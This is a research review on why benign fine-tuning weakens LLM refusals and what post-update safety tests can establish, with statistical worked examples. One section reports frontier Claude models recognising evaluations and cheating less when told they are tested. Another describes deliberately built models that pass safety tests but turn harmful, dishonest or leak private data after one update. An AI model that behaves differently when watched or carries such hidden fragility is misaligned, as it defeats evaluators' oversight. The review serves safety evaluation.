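How researchers compute the overlap also matters. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca by similarity to harmful answers alone, the lowest-ranked examples produced a rate of 53.1 percent, higher than the 46.6 percent from the highest-ranked. The lowest-ranked examples became fairly safe, at 3.8 percent, only after the researchers subtracted similarity to refusals. On Dolly, the lowest-ranked examples under this improved ranking still averaged 17.5 percent, compared with 8.2 percent for random examples.

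Guo and colleagues tested whether a model can lose its refusals without such overlap, which they call gradient conflict. They used two ranking methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, and fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set. In five of the six comparisons, the model answered fewer harmful requests than after training on random examples. In the sixth, it answered 70.6 percent, compared with 63.4 percent after training on random examples. All six models trained on low-conflict examples still answered more than 52 percent of harmful requests. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how severe the loss of refusals is but isn't necessary for it.

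The first half of that conclusion is well supported. The second is plausible, but one of Guo and colleagues' rankings compares examples only with harmful answers, a method He and colleagues had found unreliable. Some examples ranked as low-conflict may therefore have conflicted with safety quite strongly. Guo and colleagues also trained all of Llama's weights aggressively enough to damage its general knowledge, and such broad damage could weaken refusals whatever the data. A fairer test would use gentler training and a ranking that also accounts for refusals.

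### Similarity between the new data and the safety data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, study the data used to teach a model to refuse. They suspected that training on a later task would more easily overwrite safety training if the safety examples were similar to that task. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers did the safety training themselves, using pretrained Llama-2 models and a mix of general instructions and refusals. For each later task, they chose refusal examples that were most similar to it, least similar or random, judging similarity by the model's internal state at the end of each example.

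The least similar examples gave the most durable refusals, but the differences were modest. With 5,000 safety examples, the seven-billion-weight model's harmful-response rate after training on Alpaca was 44.7 percent for the most similar set and 39.7 percent for the least similar. The largest gap on harmless data was 10.3 points, in a model with 13 billion weights. In one comparison with 1,000 safety examples, the random set did worse than the most similar one, which doesn't fit the explanation. The quantity of safety data mattered at least as much, since using all 7,774 examples lowered the Alpaca figure to 32.3 percent.

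This result is in some tension with the gradient measurements. He and colleagues rank harmless examples as safer when they resemble refusals, whereas Hsiung and colleagues find harmless data more dangerous when they resemble the safety examples. Both can be true, because He and colleagues compare gradients and Hsiung and colleagues compare internal states. Similarity to the safety data is therefore a usable warning only when the measure of similarity is specified.

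Hsiung and colleagues also found that data can be risky when the examples resemble each other. They sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from a cluster of list questions. The harmful-response rate reached 56.3 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for examples chosen for their similarity to harmful ones. They suggest that the model fits a narrow dataset too closely and overwrites more of its earlier training. A hospital's consultations are a narrow dataset, although the experiment compared only a few clusters and didn't include medical conversations.

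### How curvature could bend an update towards harm

All the explanations so far concern the direction in which fine-tuning starts. Springer and colleagues argue that even if it starts in a perfectly safe direction, the path can still bend towards the sensitive directions, because the gradient changes as the weights move.

Their argument relies on the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly a model's answers react to small changes in its weights. To build it, one takes requests that test safety, samples the model's answers, and computes for each answer the gradient s of its log-probability. The matrix F is the average of s sᵀ, a table with one row and one column for every weight. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the KL divergence between the old and new answers is approximately

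½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

The eigenvectors of F are directions in weight space, and each one's eigenvalue measures how sensitive the answers are to movement along it. If the eigenvalue is 200, moving the weights by 0.01 changes the answers by ½ × 200 × 0.01² = 0.01. If the eigenvalue is 0.02, the weights have to move by 1 to change the answers by the same amount.

Springer and colleagues measure safety by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers, and call the fall in this number the loss of safety. They assume that the original model already matches the ideal answers exactly. Under this assumption, the loss equals the KL divergence, which the formula above approximates.

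They then define the Alignment Instability Condition, which has three parts. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the original weights, H the matrix of the loss's second derivatives (how the gradient changes as each weight changes), and P the projection that keeps only the part of a vector lying along the sensitive directions.

1. *Low-rank sensitivity.* A small number d of directions have eigenvalues of at least λ, and all the other eigenvalues add up to almost nothing.
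2. *Initial orthogonality.* The first gradient has almost no component along those directions: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε for some small ε.
3. *Curvature coupling.* The change in the gradient does have such a component: ‖F^½ P H g‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ.

The argument treats fine-tuning as a smooth motion in which the weights always move against the current gradient. Time t then corresponds roughly to the step size multiplied by the number of steps. The initial velocity is −g. As the weights move, the gradient changes at the rate −Hg, so the velocity changes at the rate +Hg. This acceleration gives the path to second order:

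θ(t) − θ(0) = −t g + ½ t² H g + terms of order t³

Along the sensitive directions, the term in t nearly vanishes because of initial orthogonality. The term in t² remains because of the coupling. Weighted by F^½, the drift is therefore at least about ½γt². The loss of safety is half the square of the weighted drift, which gives

loss of safety ≈ ½ (½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8

as a lower estimate. Springer and colleagues call this growth with the fourth power of time a quartic law.

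A model with two weights, x and y, illustrates the mechanism. Both start at zero, and only y affects safety, with a safety loss of 100y². The new task's loss is −x − 0.1xy, so raising x lowers it at once, but raising y lowers it only when x is above zero. At the start the gradient is (−1, 0), so the first step changes only x. When x has reached 0.1, the gradient is (−1, −0.01), and y begins to rise. To a close approximation, x = t and y = 0.05t² after training for time t.

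| Time t | x | y | Loss of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.000025 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.0004 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.008 | 0.0064 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.032 | 0.10 |

Whenever the training time doubles, y grows fourfold and the loss of safety grows sixteenfold. A defence that checked only the first gradient would find no reason to block the training.

### What the quartic law leaves unproved

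Springer and colleagues describe the loss of safety under their condition as inevitable, but their derivation assumes the coupling, and the proof has gaps even under that assumption.

The proof's final step combines the t⁴ term with an error term of order t³. For small t, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the error could outweigh the t⁴ term. The two-weight example avoids this problem because its safety loss is exactly quadratic. It may be possible to repair the proof more generally. If the first direction has exactly no effect on the answers, the cubic error must be zero, because a KL divergence can't be negative whichever way the weights move. But other t⁴ terms would remain, and they might cancel the effect of the coupling.

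The published law also has the form λγ²t⁴, which counts the curvature twice. The definition of γ already includes the Fisher matrix, and the proof ends with γ²t⁴. The extra λ doesn't change the fourth power, but it would affect any comparison of two models based on the formula.

The law can hold only in a limited stretch of early training. If the first gradient is not exactly orthogonal to the sensitive directions, its small component along them moves the weights in proportion to t, which at first outweighs the drift in t². In the example, a sideways speed of 0.01 in y would dominate until t = 0.2. Later, the terms that the expansion leaves out dominate. The sensitive directions also rotate as the weights change. An appendix to the paper covers this case, but the rotation adds a correction that also grows with t², so the conclusion holds only when the coupling is strong enough to outweigh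 that correction.

If the original model's safety behaviour is assumed to be perfect, fine-tuning can only make safety worse or leave it unchanged, because a KL divergence is never negative. But Khan and colleagues found many fine-tuned models that had improved on some safety benchmarks. Springer and colleagues also give a weaker version of the assumption, although to second order it rules out improvement too.

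The most important gap is that nobody has measured the coupling in these experiments. Springer and colleagues say that the necessary second derivatives take too much computation. That may be too pessimistic for small models, because multiplying H by a single vector takes far less computation than finding H itself. Until someone measures the coupling, the third part of the condition remains a hypothesis about real models.

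### How the curvature explanation compares with measurements

The timing of safety loss offers an indirect test of the quartic law. If the law held for a whole training run, only one sixteenth of the final loss of safety would have occurred by the halfway point. In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, almost 90 percent of the rise in harmful answers came in the first 10 of more than 600 steps. The comparison isn't exact, because a harmful-response rate is not a KL divergence and 10 large steps may already be outside the law's range. But those runs look much more like the simpler case that Springer and colleagues set aside, in which the first gradient already overlaps with the sensitive directions and the loss of safety grows with t².

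In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on harmful examples and used the change in its weights as a "danger" direction. They then fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly and measured how far its weights had moved in that direction at each step. The weights moved fast at first and then slowed down, whereas drift proportional to t² would start slowly and speed up. A safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the fast early movement, then dropped below 1 as the movement slowed. This late collapse fits the idea that moderate drift does little until it crosses some threshold. The fast early movement casts doubt on the premise that harmless updates start out orthogonal to harm, but it doesn't refute the curvature explanation, because the danger direction may differ from the sensitive directions in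 the Fisher matrix.

There is better evidence for low-rank sensitivity. Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix separately for each weight matrix and found that a few eigenvalues dominated. Guo and colleagues found the same. In their Llama model, the largest eigenvalues accounted for 49 percent of the measured total for safety but only 27 percent for science questions. This comparison matters because both teams used just 100 examples. A matrix estimated from 100 gradients can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so some concentration would appear even if the true matrix had none.

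Springer and colleagues devised an overlap score to connect the geometry with harm. They took the change fine-tuning made to each weight matrix, compressed it to 4,096 numbers by random projection, and calculated how strongly it pointed along the sensitive directions of the Fisher matrix. They scored two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, each fine-tuned on seven datasets.

When they trained all the weights, the score was high for openly harmful data and for bad medical and risky financial advice, and low for ordinary summaries, maths and random Alpaca examples. This roughly matched how harmful the models became. The exception was the set of Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected using their gradients. These examples are harmless in content, but training on them did serious damage, and the score didn't clearly separate them from the safe datasets. The score therefore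 clearly flagged only data whose content would already have raised suspicion, and not the harmless examples whose effect most needs explaining.

With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harm for either model. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original Fisher matrix doesn't describe, or that the score misses the curvature coupling. For now, the score is least informative for the kind of fine-tuning a hospital would probably use. They also present the score as a way to assess risk in advance. It can be calculated before the safety tests but not before training, because the formula uses the final change in the weights.

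Even where the score works, it doesn't test the quartic law, because it measures only where the weights ended up. A large overlap could come from either a bad initial direction or a curved path.

Guo and colleagues also found that safety training reduced the largest eigenvalues of the safety Fisher matrix by a factor of about 100 in most layers. This left the model in a flatter region, which complicates the picture of safety as a sharp, brittle structure. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised sensitivity again in the last layers, by a factor of 11 in one part of the final layer, compared with 1.2 for science questions. Part of the initial flattening probably comes from measuring it with gradients on refusals, which shrink as a model becomes more certain of refusing. But if sensitivity can grow elevenfold during such a short update, a Fisher matrix computed on the original model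 may badly underestimate how much the later steps can change its answers.

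## What safety tests on a fine-tuned model can establish

Nobody can yet predict how much a given update will weaken a model's safety behaviour, so the hospital has to test its model after fine-tuning it. A test can prove that the updated model sometimes gives harmful answers. It can also put an upper limit on how often this happens, but only for requests like those in the test, and only if someone recognises the harmful answers. To turn a list of requests into a claim about patients, the hospital has to choose the requests, sample the model's answers, judge them, average the results and infer what will happen in use. A mistake at any step can make the conclusion wrong without making the final percentage look unusual.

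### What a test without failures proves

The limit of 0.6 percent after 500 refusals comes from a short calculation, which works the same way for a longer test. Suppose the hospital sends 1,000 harmful requests and the model refuses them all. If the true failure rate is p, the model refuses one randomly drawn request with probability 1 − p, and 1,000 independent ones with probability (1 − p)^1000. This probability shrinks as p grows. It reaches 5 percent when

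(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The hospital can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is at most 0.3 percent. For any reasonably large number of tests n, the limit is close to 3/n. (Hoeffding's inequality does a similar job when each test gives a score instead of a pass or a fail.)

| Tests, all without failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Harmful answers this allows in 10 million similar requests |
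|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2.6 million |
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

The last column gives upper limits, not forecasts. The true rate could be zero, but the test can't establish that. A test with a few failures still sets a limit, but a higher one. One failure in 1,000 tests raises the limit to about 0.47 percent, and five raise it to about 1.05 percent.

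The calculation no longer holds if the hospital uses the same test to choose between models. Suppose it fine-tunes 20 versions, each of which fails 0.3 percent of the time, and releases one that had no failures in the test. Each version has a 5 percent chance of having none, so the chance that at least one has none is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. Developers normally try several settings and keep the best model, so the final test needs requests that weren't used to choose the model.

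### Requests that resemble real ones

The limit applies only to the population of requests the hospital sampled for its tests. Suppose the model refuses every direct request for harm but answers 20 percent of those disguised as questions about caring for a relative. If 1 percent of the test requests are disguised, the failure rate on the test population is 0.2 percent, and the model has about a one in seven chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure. If 30 percent of the harmful requests in real use are disguised, the model will answer 6 percent of all harmful requests.

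Public benchmarks aren't samples of anyone's real messages. SORRY-Bench contains 440 requests, 10 for each of 44 categories, so that it covers the categories equally. The hospital could draw requests from its own logs instead, which would better match what its patients send, but collecting 1,000 harmful ones might take a very long time.

A low failure rate in tests gives less assurance against people who are trying to break the model. If the model fails on 0.3 percent of independent attempts, a user has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 231 attempts and a 95 percent chance in 1,000. Real attackers will usually need fewer attempts because they can use each refusal to improve the next request. A sample of requests collected beforehand cannot represent the ones attackers devise in response to the model.

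The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has experts attack models in this way. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system it tested could be bypassed in some way, but the time its experts needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. That is real progress, but the time taken measures an attacker's effort, and nobody can convert it into a failure rate.

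### Variation between answers and between training runs

Fraser and colleagues studied how much a safety score can vary when nothing important has changed. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, with LoRA on Dolly and on an equally large subset of Alpaca. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which are numbers that determine a program's random choices, and saved the model after each of five passes over the data. These runs, and some extra ones on answers that Llama itself had written, produced 150 saved models, which they tested on SORRY-Bench.

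The researchers sampled answers at two temperatures. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. At 0.7, a fine-tuned Llama model once scolded a user who asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, then wrote the abuse when given the same request again.

The training seed also affected the score. After four passes over Dolly, Llama's harmful-response rate was 73 percent with one seed and 82 percent with another. This is the widest gap that Fraser and colleagues report, so part of it is probably due to chance in sampling the answers. Still, a hospital that compared two training methods with one run of each could easily mistake a difference of this size for an improvement.

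The higher temperature raised the average rate for the Llama models and had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. But the ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that a team with only one Llama run might have concluded that the higher temperature lowered the rate. Fraser and colleagues recommend testing at every setting that users can change.

Sampling each request many times helps find occasional failures, but repeated answers don't count as new tests in the zero-failure calculation. Suppose 1 percent of requests always get a harmful answer and the rest never do. A test of 1,000 different requests would miss the problem about once in 23,000 tries. A test of 50 requests, each sent 20 times, also produces 1,000 answers, but it has a 61 percent chance of including none of the bad requests.

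*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers per model to 90 requests. For its comparison of temperatures, it calculated the margin of error by resampling the requests, which avoids the mistake of treating every answer as independent. It also warns that models with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in the number of failures to expect in use.

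### Judges that misread answers

Fraser and colleagues had 432 sets of answers to judge, roughly 190,000 in total. Few teams can pay people to read that many, so most use another language model as the judge. Fraser and colleagues used a Mistral model that the SORRY-Bench team had trained on 2,640 human-labelled examples. Its agreement with human labels was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

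A judge can be much less accurate on answers unlike those it was trained on. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets, with four LoRA settings for each combination. They sent the models 1,840 harmful requests from four benchmark sets. Their main judge was Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta.

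One of the datasets, ARC, consists of school science questions with single-letter answers. Training on it appeared to raise Qwen3-4B's harmful-response rate from 27.0 to 48.7 percent and Qwen3-8B's from 6.8 to 35.8 percent. The researchers read the output of one Qwen3-4B model trained this way and found that it had mostly replied to the harmful requests with a single character, and that Llama Guard had labelled many of these replies unsafe.

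A Llama model trained on true-or-false questions did something similar. When asked how to destroy the evidence of a killing, it replied "FALSE", and the judge marked this as unsafe. The judge gave the same label to the original model's answer, which opened with a refusal and then offered tips on cleaning bloodstained clothing, although only that answer would have helped someone destroy evidence.

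Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text, because high values can reveal incoherent answers. The hospital's staff should also read some of the answers. Incoherent answers are less likely after training on consultations, which are ordinary prose, than after training on single letters, but the check takes only an afternoon.

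Judges can also give different results because they measure different things. The SORRY-Bench judge measures whether a model complies with the request, whereas Llama Guard detects harmful content. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' smallest Llama model, harmful content often became rarer with further training while compliance increased. This may partly explain why more passes over the data generally improved safety in their experiments but worsened it or left it unchanged in Fraser and colleagues' experiments, which counted compliance. The later experiments also used a step size ten times larger, so the choice of judge can't be the whole explanation.

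### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

If the hospital knows how often its judge errs, it can allow for the errors. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, have people label a small set of answers and use it to estimate two numbers. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. A model whose true failure rate is exactly at the permitted limit α should then have this share of its answers flagged:

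FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

The model passes only if the judge flags clearly less than this. The required margin depends on the sizes of both samples, because the estimates of the judge's errors are uncertain. The method keeps the chance of approving an unsafe model below a chosen level, such as 5 percent, if all the answers are independent samples from the same population.

The correction can make the test very hard to pass when harmful answers are rare. Suppose the limit is 1 percent harmful answers, and staff read 1,000 answers and find four harmful ones. The judge caught three of the four and wrongly flagged 20 of the 996 harmless answers. At those error rates, it would flag about 2.7 percent of answers from a model at the limit. If the judge then labels 10,000 more answers, the model passes under Feng and colleagues' formula only if the judge flags fewer than about 1.9 percent of them. But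 the judge flags about 2 percent of harmless answers, so even a model that gave no harmful answers would probably fail.

The hospital would do better to ignore the judge in this case, because four harmful answers among 1,000 checked by humans are few enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below 1 percent. Feng and colleagues prove that their method beats using the human labels alone only when the judge is good enough, and their main example uses a much looser limit of 25 percent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a few human labels with many from a judge in a related way to estimate the failure rate itself.

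The judge's error rates also have to be measured on answers from the model under test. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) reports that a change in writing style alone raised the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges checked on one model's answers do worse on another's. Fine-tuning often changes a model's style, frequently on purpose, so the hospital can't assume that a judge it checked on the original model still works on the updated one.

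Medical advice may be especially hard for a model to judge. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better with explicit harm such as violence. If the same holds in medicine, the judge would be weakest on the answers most likely to hurt a patient.

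### What an average leaves out

A model that answered every request in one of SORRY-Bench's 44 categories and refused everything else would have a harmful-response rate of only 2.3 percent. If that category were medical advice, a hospital using the model would have a serious problem despite the good score. Scoring each category separately also establishes little, because a model that refuses all ten requests in a category could still have a failure rate of up to 26 percent there, at 95 percent confidence.

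Pooling several benchmarks gives the largest one the most influence. Of the 1,840 requests in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests, 700 came from a single benchmark. After training on school maths, one of their Llama models was clearly safer than the original on SORRY-Bench and less safe on another benchmark, a difference that a pooled average would have hidden. Benchmarks also disagreed in this way in the study of 100 models.

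Averages of yes-or-no labels also count all failures as equally bad. Fraser and colleagues asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use on a mother-in-law at a family dinner. Llama gave a nearly harmless remark about the economy, and Mistral gave a list of crude insults. The judge counted both answers as failures. A separate tool that scores toxicity from 0 to 1 gave Llama's answer 0.04 and Mistral's 0.90.

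### Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

When failures are much rarer than one in n, a test of n requests will almost always show none. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that the result then can't show whether the probability of failure is one in 10 billion or 10 billion times smaller than that. Researchers have looked for ways to learn more from the same number of requests.

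Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that each test request produces a harmful answer. This probability is small but not zero even for a request that the model refuses every time in a short test. They rank the requests by this probability and extend the trend among the ten highest.

Suppose the riskiest 1 percent of requests each have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1 percent have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it falls by a third with every further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The worst of 10,000 requests would then have a chance of about 10⁻²·⁷, or one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 a chance of about one in 60. A test of 1,000 requests could therefore predict that a larger set would include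 one that fails fairly often, even if the model refused every request in the test.

Jones and colleagues tested this on several Claude models, using machine-written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. However, the method underestimated the probability for the worst request about a third of the time, which would make a model look safer than it is.

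Most of these experiments calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that is quick. A more realistic version sampled at least a million full answers, with 100 or more for each of 10,000 requests. The researchers assumed that later requests would come from the same population as the test requests, and they did not consider attackers who adapt. Their method gives the hospital a better idea of where problems may appear, but it does not give a limit that the hospital could promise to stay below.

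Other methods analyse the model's internal numbers instead of its text. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses these numbers to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ by splitting a rare event into steps. If each of nine steps has a one in ten chance given the step before it, the whole event has a chance of 10⁻⁹, and each step is common enough to measure. The estimates are only as accurate as the paper's statistical description of the internal numbers. The models had one, two or four layers, and the rare event was a specific token being the most probable, which is much easier to define than a harmful paragraph.

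Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, work with larger models and whole safety tasks. They use the model's internal state to identify unfinished answers that seem likely to end in a failure, and repeatedly shift their sampling towards those answers. This was more efficient than ordinary sampling. The hospital could use such a method because it holds the model's weights, but a customer of an online service usually couldn't.

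### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. AISI has found signs that this may not hold for the most capable models. In 96 percent of the runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Considering this sometimes seems to change what a model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a forum post that peralice calls very tentative, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent when peralice added one line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. A model's awareness that it may be in a test casts more doubt on a pass than on a failure. Järviniemi, Souly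 and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. These are frontier models, and a small model like the hospital's may not react to tests at all.

### Where tests work well

Tests are much better at finding problems than at ruling them out. If 30 of 1,000 correctly judged answers are harmful, the hospital can be 95 percent confident that the model's rate of harmful answers is above 2 percent.

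Tests can also detect large changes despite the noise. Scores in Fraser and colleagues' experiments varied with the seed and the temperature, but for both open models and both datasets, the fine-tuned versions complied with substantially more harmful requests than the original. The hospital doesn't need a precise failure rate to decide against releasing a model whose rate has risen from 5 to 20 percent.

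Testers don't need a model's weights or a theory of how it works. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini through the company's online service, for about $17 or $38 a run depending on the dataset, and gave it nearly the same tests as the open models. Its harmful-response rate fell. They think OpenAI applied extra safety measures during training or when the model answered, but they couldn't tell which from outside. OpenAI also flagged their account for generating political campaign material, almost certainly because of the benchmark, and they had to drop ten of the 440 requests. A customer deciding whether to use the service could still have relied on the result, because the test covered the model together with any safeguards OpenAI applied.

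## Why tests before an update cannot certify the model after it

Bakman and colleagues prove that no amount of testing before an update can by itself assure how a model will behave afterwards. Two networks can give the same answer to every possible input and still behave very differently after the same update. The hospital therefore cannot rely on thorough tests of the downloaded model alone for assurance about every later version, even though this would be cheaper than testing after every round of fine-tuning.

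### Alignment before and after an update

The theorem uses the specification by forbidden pairs. Let O be the set of these pairs, each a request x and an answer y, and let f_θ be the function that a model with weights θ computes. The model is statically aligned if

f_θ(x) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O

Black-box evaluation is meant to check whether a model is statically aligned, which means that it avoids every forbidden pair before any update. A model is robustly aligned for an update dataset V if it still avoids every forbidden pair after one gradient step of any size on V. This includes a step of size zero, which leaves the model unchanged, so every robustly aligned model is also statically aligned.

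Their first theorem shows that static alignment doesn't imply robust alignment, and that no black-box evaluation can certify robust alignment, even with unlimited requests. Apart from a few special cases, this holds for any forbidden pairs and any update data. For example, the data could be school maths problems and the forbidden answer a recipe for a bomb.

The second part is a bigger problem for the hospital's plan. An evaluation based only on outputs must give the same result for two networks with identical outputs. If one of them stays safe after the update and the other doesn't, a sound evaluation can't certify either. Proving the theorem therefore only requires showing that such pairs of networks exist.

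### The same outputs from different weights

A network with only two weights, f(x) = w₂ · w₁ · x, shows how this can happen. It returns its input unchanged whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1, so no test of its outputs can distinguish the two versions.

We now train each version for one step on a single example, x = 1 with the target y = 2. The loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.1. Both versions output 1, so both have an error of 1 − 2 = −1. Because x is 1, the gradient for each weight is the error multiplied by the *other* weight.

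| | Balanced network | Lopsided network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Output before | 1 | 1 |
| Gradients | −1 and −1 | −0.1 and −10 |
| Weights after | 1.1 and 1.1 | 10.01 and 1.1 |
| Output after | 1.21 | 11.01 |

In the lopsided network, the small weight has a large gradient because the network multiplies it by 10. The step raises that weight from 0.1 to 1.1, and the large weight magnifies the change. If outputs above 10 are forbidden, this step makes the lopsided network unsafe but not the balanced one.

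For any two weights whose product is 1, the output after this step is

1.01 + 0.1 × (w₁² + w₂²)

The sum of squares is 2 for the balanced network and 100.01 for the lopsided one, and it has no upper limit. So for any output above 1.21, someone could find weights that produce it after the step but leave every output before the step unchanged.

The lopsided network would be easy to catch during training because its loss jumps from 0.5 to about 40.6, while the other network's falls to 0.31. The theorem is more worrying than this example because the forbidden output can appear on an input that isn't in the training data.

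### From two weights to a whole layer

The proof does the same thing with matrices. Bakman and colleagues replace the model with a simpler network that approximates it, freeze everything except two linear layers at the end, and write these as W₂W₁. They then insert an invertible matrix A and its inverse:

W₂W₁ = (W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁)

The product stays the same, but the gradients of the two new matrices depend on A. In the two-weight network, rescaling can only change how far the output rises. With at least two hidden units, A can stretch one direction more than another, so it can also control whether the output for some other input rises or falls. The proof shows how to choose A, for any fixed step size, input x₀ and number τ, so that the updated network outputs exactly τ for x₀.

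The special cases are mostly coincidences, such as two vectors being exactly parallel or exactly perpendicular. A less unusual case is when the model already fits the update data perfectly, so the gradient is zero and the update doesn't change the model.

Chat models differ considerably from the network in the proof, which outputs a single number and learns from squared errors. Bakman and colleagues say that the construction extends to other losses. Transformers, the design behind most chat models, can also have different weights but identical outputs. They contain pairs of matrices that affect the output only through their product, such as the "query" and "key" matrices that determine which earlier tokens matter. Doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves every prediction unchanged. Kim (2026) proves in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* that no standard training method keeps two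 such versions equivalent as they learn.

That proof covers AdamW, the usual method for training language models. The size of AdamW's steps depends little on the size of the gradient, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. In the example, its first step would change every weight by about 0.1, giving outputs of 1.21 and 2.02. Kim also rescaled the matrix pairs in a partly trained language model with 124 million weights. The edit barely changed the model's loss at the point where training resumed, but the final perplexity was 3.78 higher than without the edit.

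A second theorem shows that a network with a hidden layer of width h can hide up to h − 1 forbidden input-answer pairs that a single update can produce at once. Each pair adds one equation that the rescaled weights must satisfy, and a wide layer has more unknowns than equations. A layer 4,096 units wide could hide 4,095 pairs if its inputs also had 4,096 dimensions.

Bakman and colleagues say that the hidden misalignment grows linearly with the number of hidden parameters and has no limit. But the number of pairs is unlimited only if the network can be arbitrarily wide. The construction also needs the input dimension to grow with the width, so hiding twice as many pairs takes about four times as many weights in that layer.

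Their capacity experiment used one language model with three billion weights. As the rank of the LoRA adapter (the width of its added matrices) increased from 2 to 16, the number of random sequences the model could hide until an update rose roughly in line with it. They read this as evidence that larger models can hide more, but they varied the size of the adapter and did not compare models of different sizes.

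### A language model that failed after one update

To find out whether real language models can behave like this, Bakman and colleagues built some that pass safety tests but fail them after a harmless update. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B on AdvBench. A score of 1 means the judge, Llama Guard 3, classified every answer as safe. Each update was a single gradient step with a step size of 0.0001.

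| Data used for the update | Ordinary model | Deliberately fragile model |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the update) | 0.975 | 0.954 |
| The 32 Alpaca examples the model was built around | 0.973 | 0.085 |
| Other Alpaca examples | 0.973 | 0.094 |
| Dolly | 0.987 | 0.223 |
| School maths problems | 0.975 | 0.923 |

A hospital that tested both models before the update would have had little reason to prefer one over the other. After one fine-tuning step on 32 harmless examples, the fragile model answered nearly every harmful request. Llama Guard can mislabel incoherent answers, but the average harm score from a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, also rose for the fragile model, from 1.3 to 4.6 on a scale of 1 to 5.

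After the update, a fragile model with seven billion weights saw its score fall from 0.948 to 0.044 on AdvBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Honesty and privacy could fail too. A version built to become dishonest answered 54.9 percent of trivia questions correctly before the update and 6.2 percent after it. Another went from leaking none of the private facts in a test to leaking all of them, while its general knowledge hardly changed.

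More training repaired only part of the damage. After 200 steps, the smaller model's score was 0.185 when trained on the original Alpaca examples and 0.317 when trained on other Alpaca examples. An ordinary fine-tuning run of that length would therefore not have removed the problem.

A step on maths problems, which are unlike Alpaca's general instructions, barely affected the fragile model. But when the researchers built a version for steps ten times larger, a single step on maths raised its harm score from 1.0 to 4.9. Dissimilar data therefore offer less protection than the table suggests.

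The demonstration failed when the steps were ten times smaller. The resulting model scored only 0.54 before the update and 0.53 after it, so any competent test would have rejected it from the start. This is mildly reassuring for people who fine-tune with very small steps, but it shows only that this way of building a fragile model didn't work at that step size.

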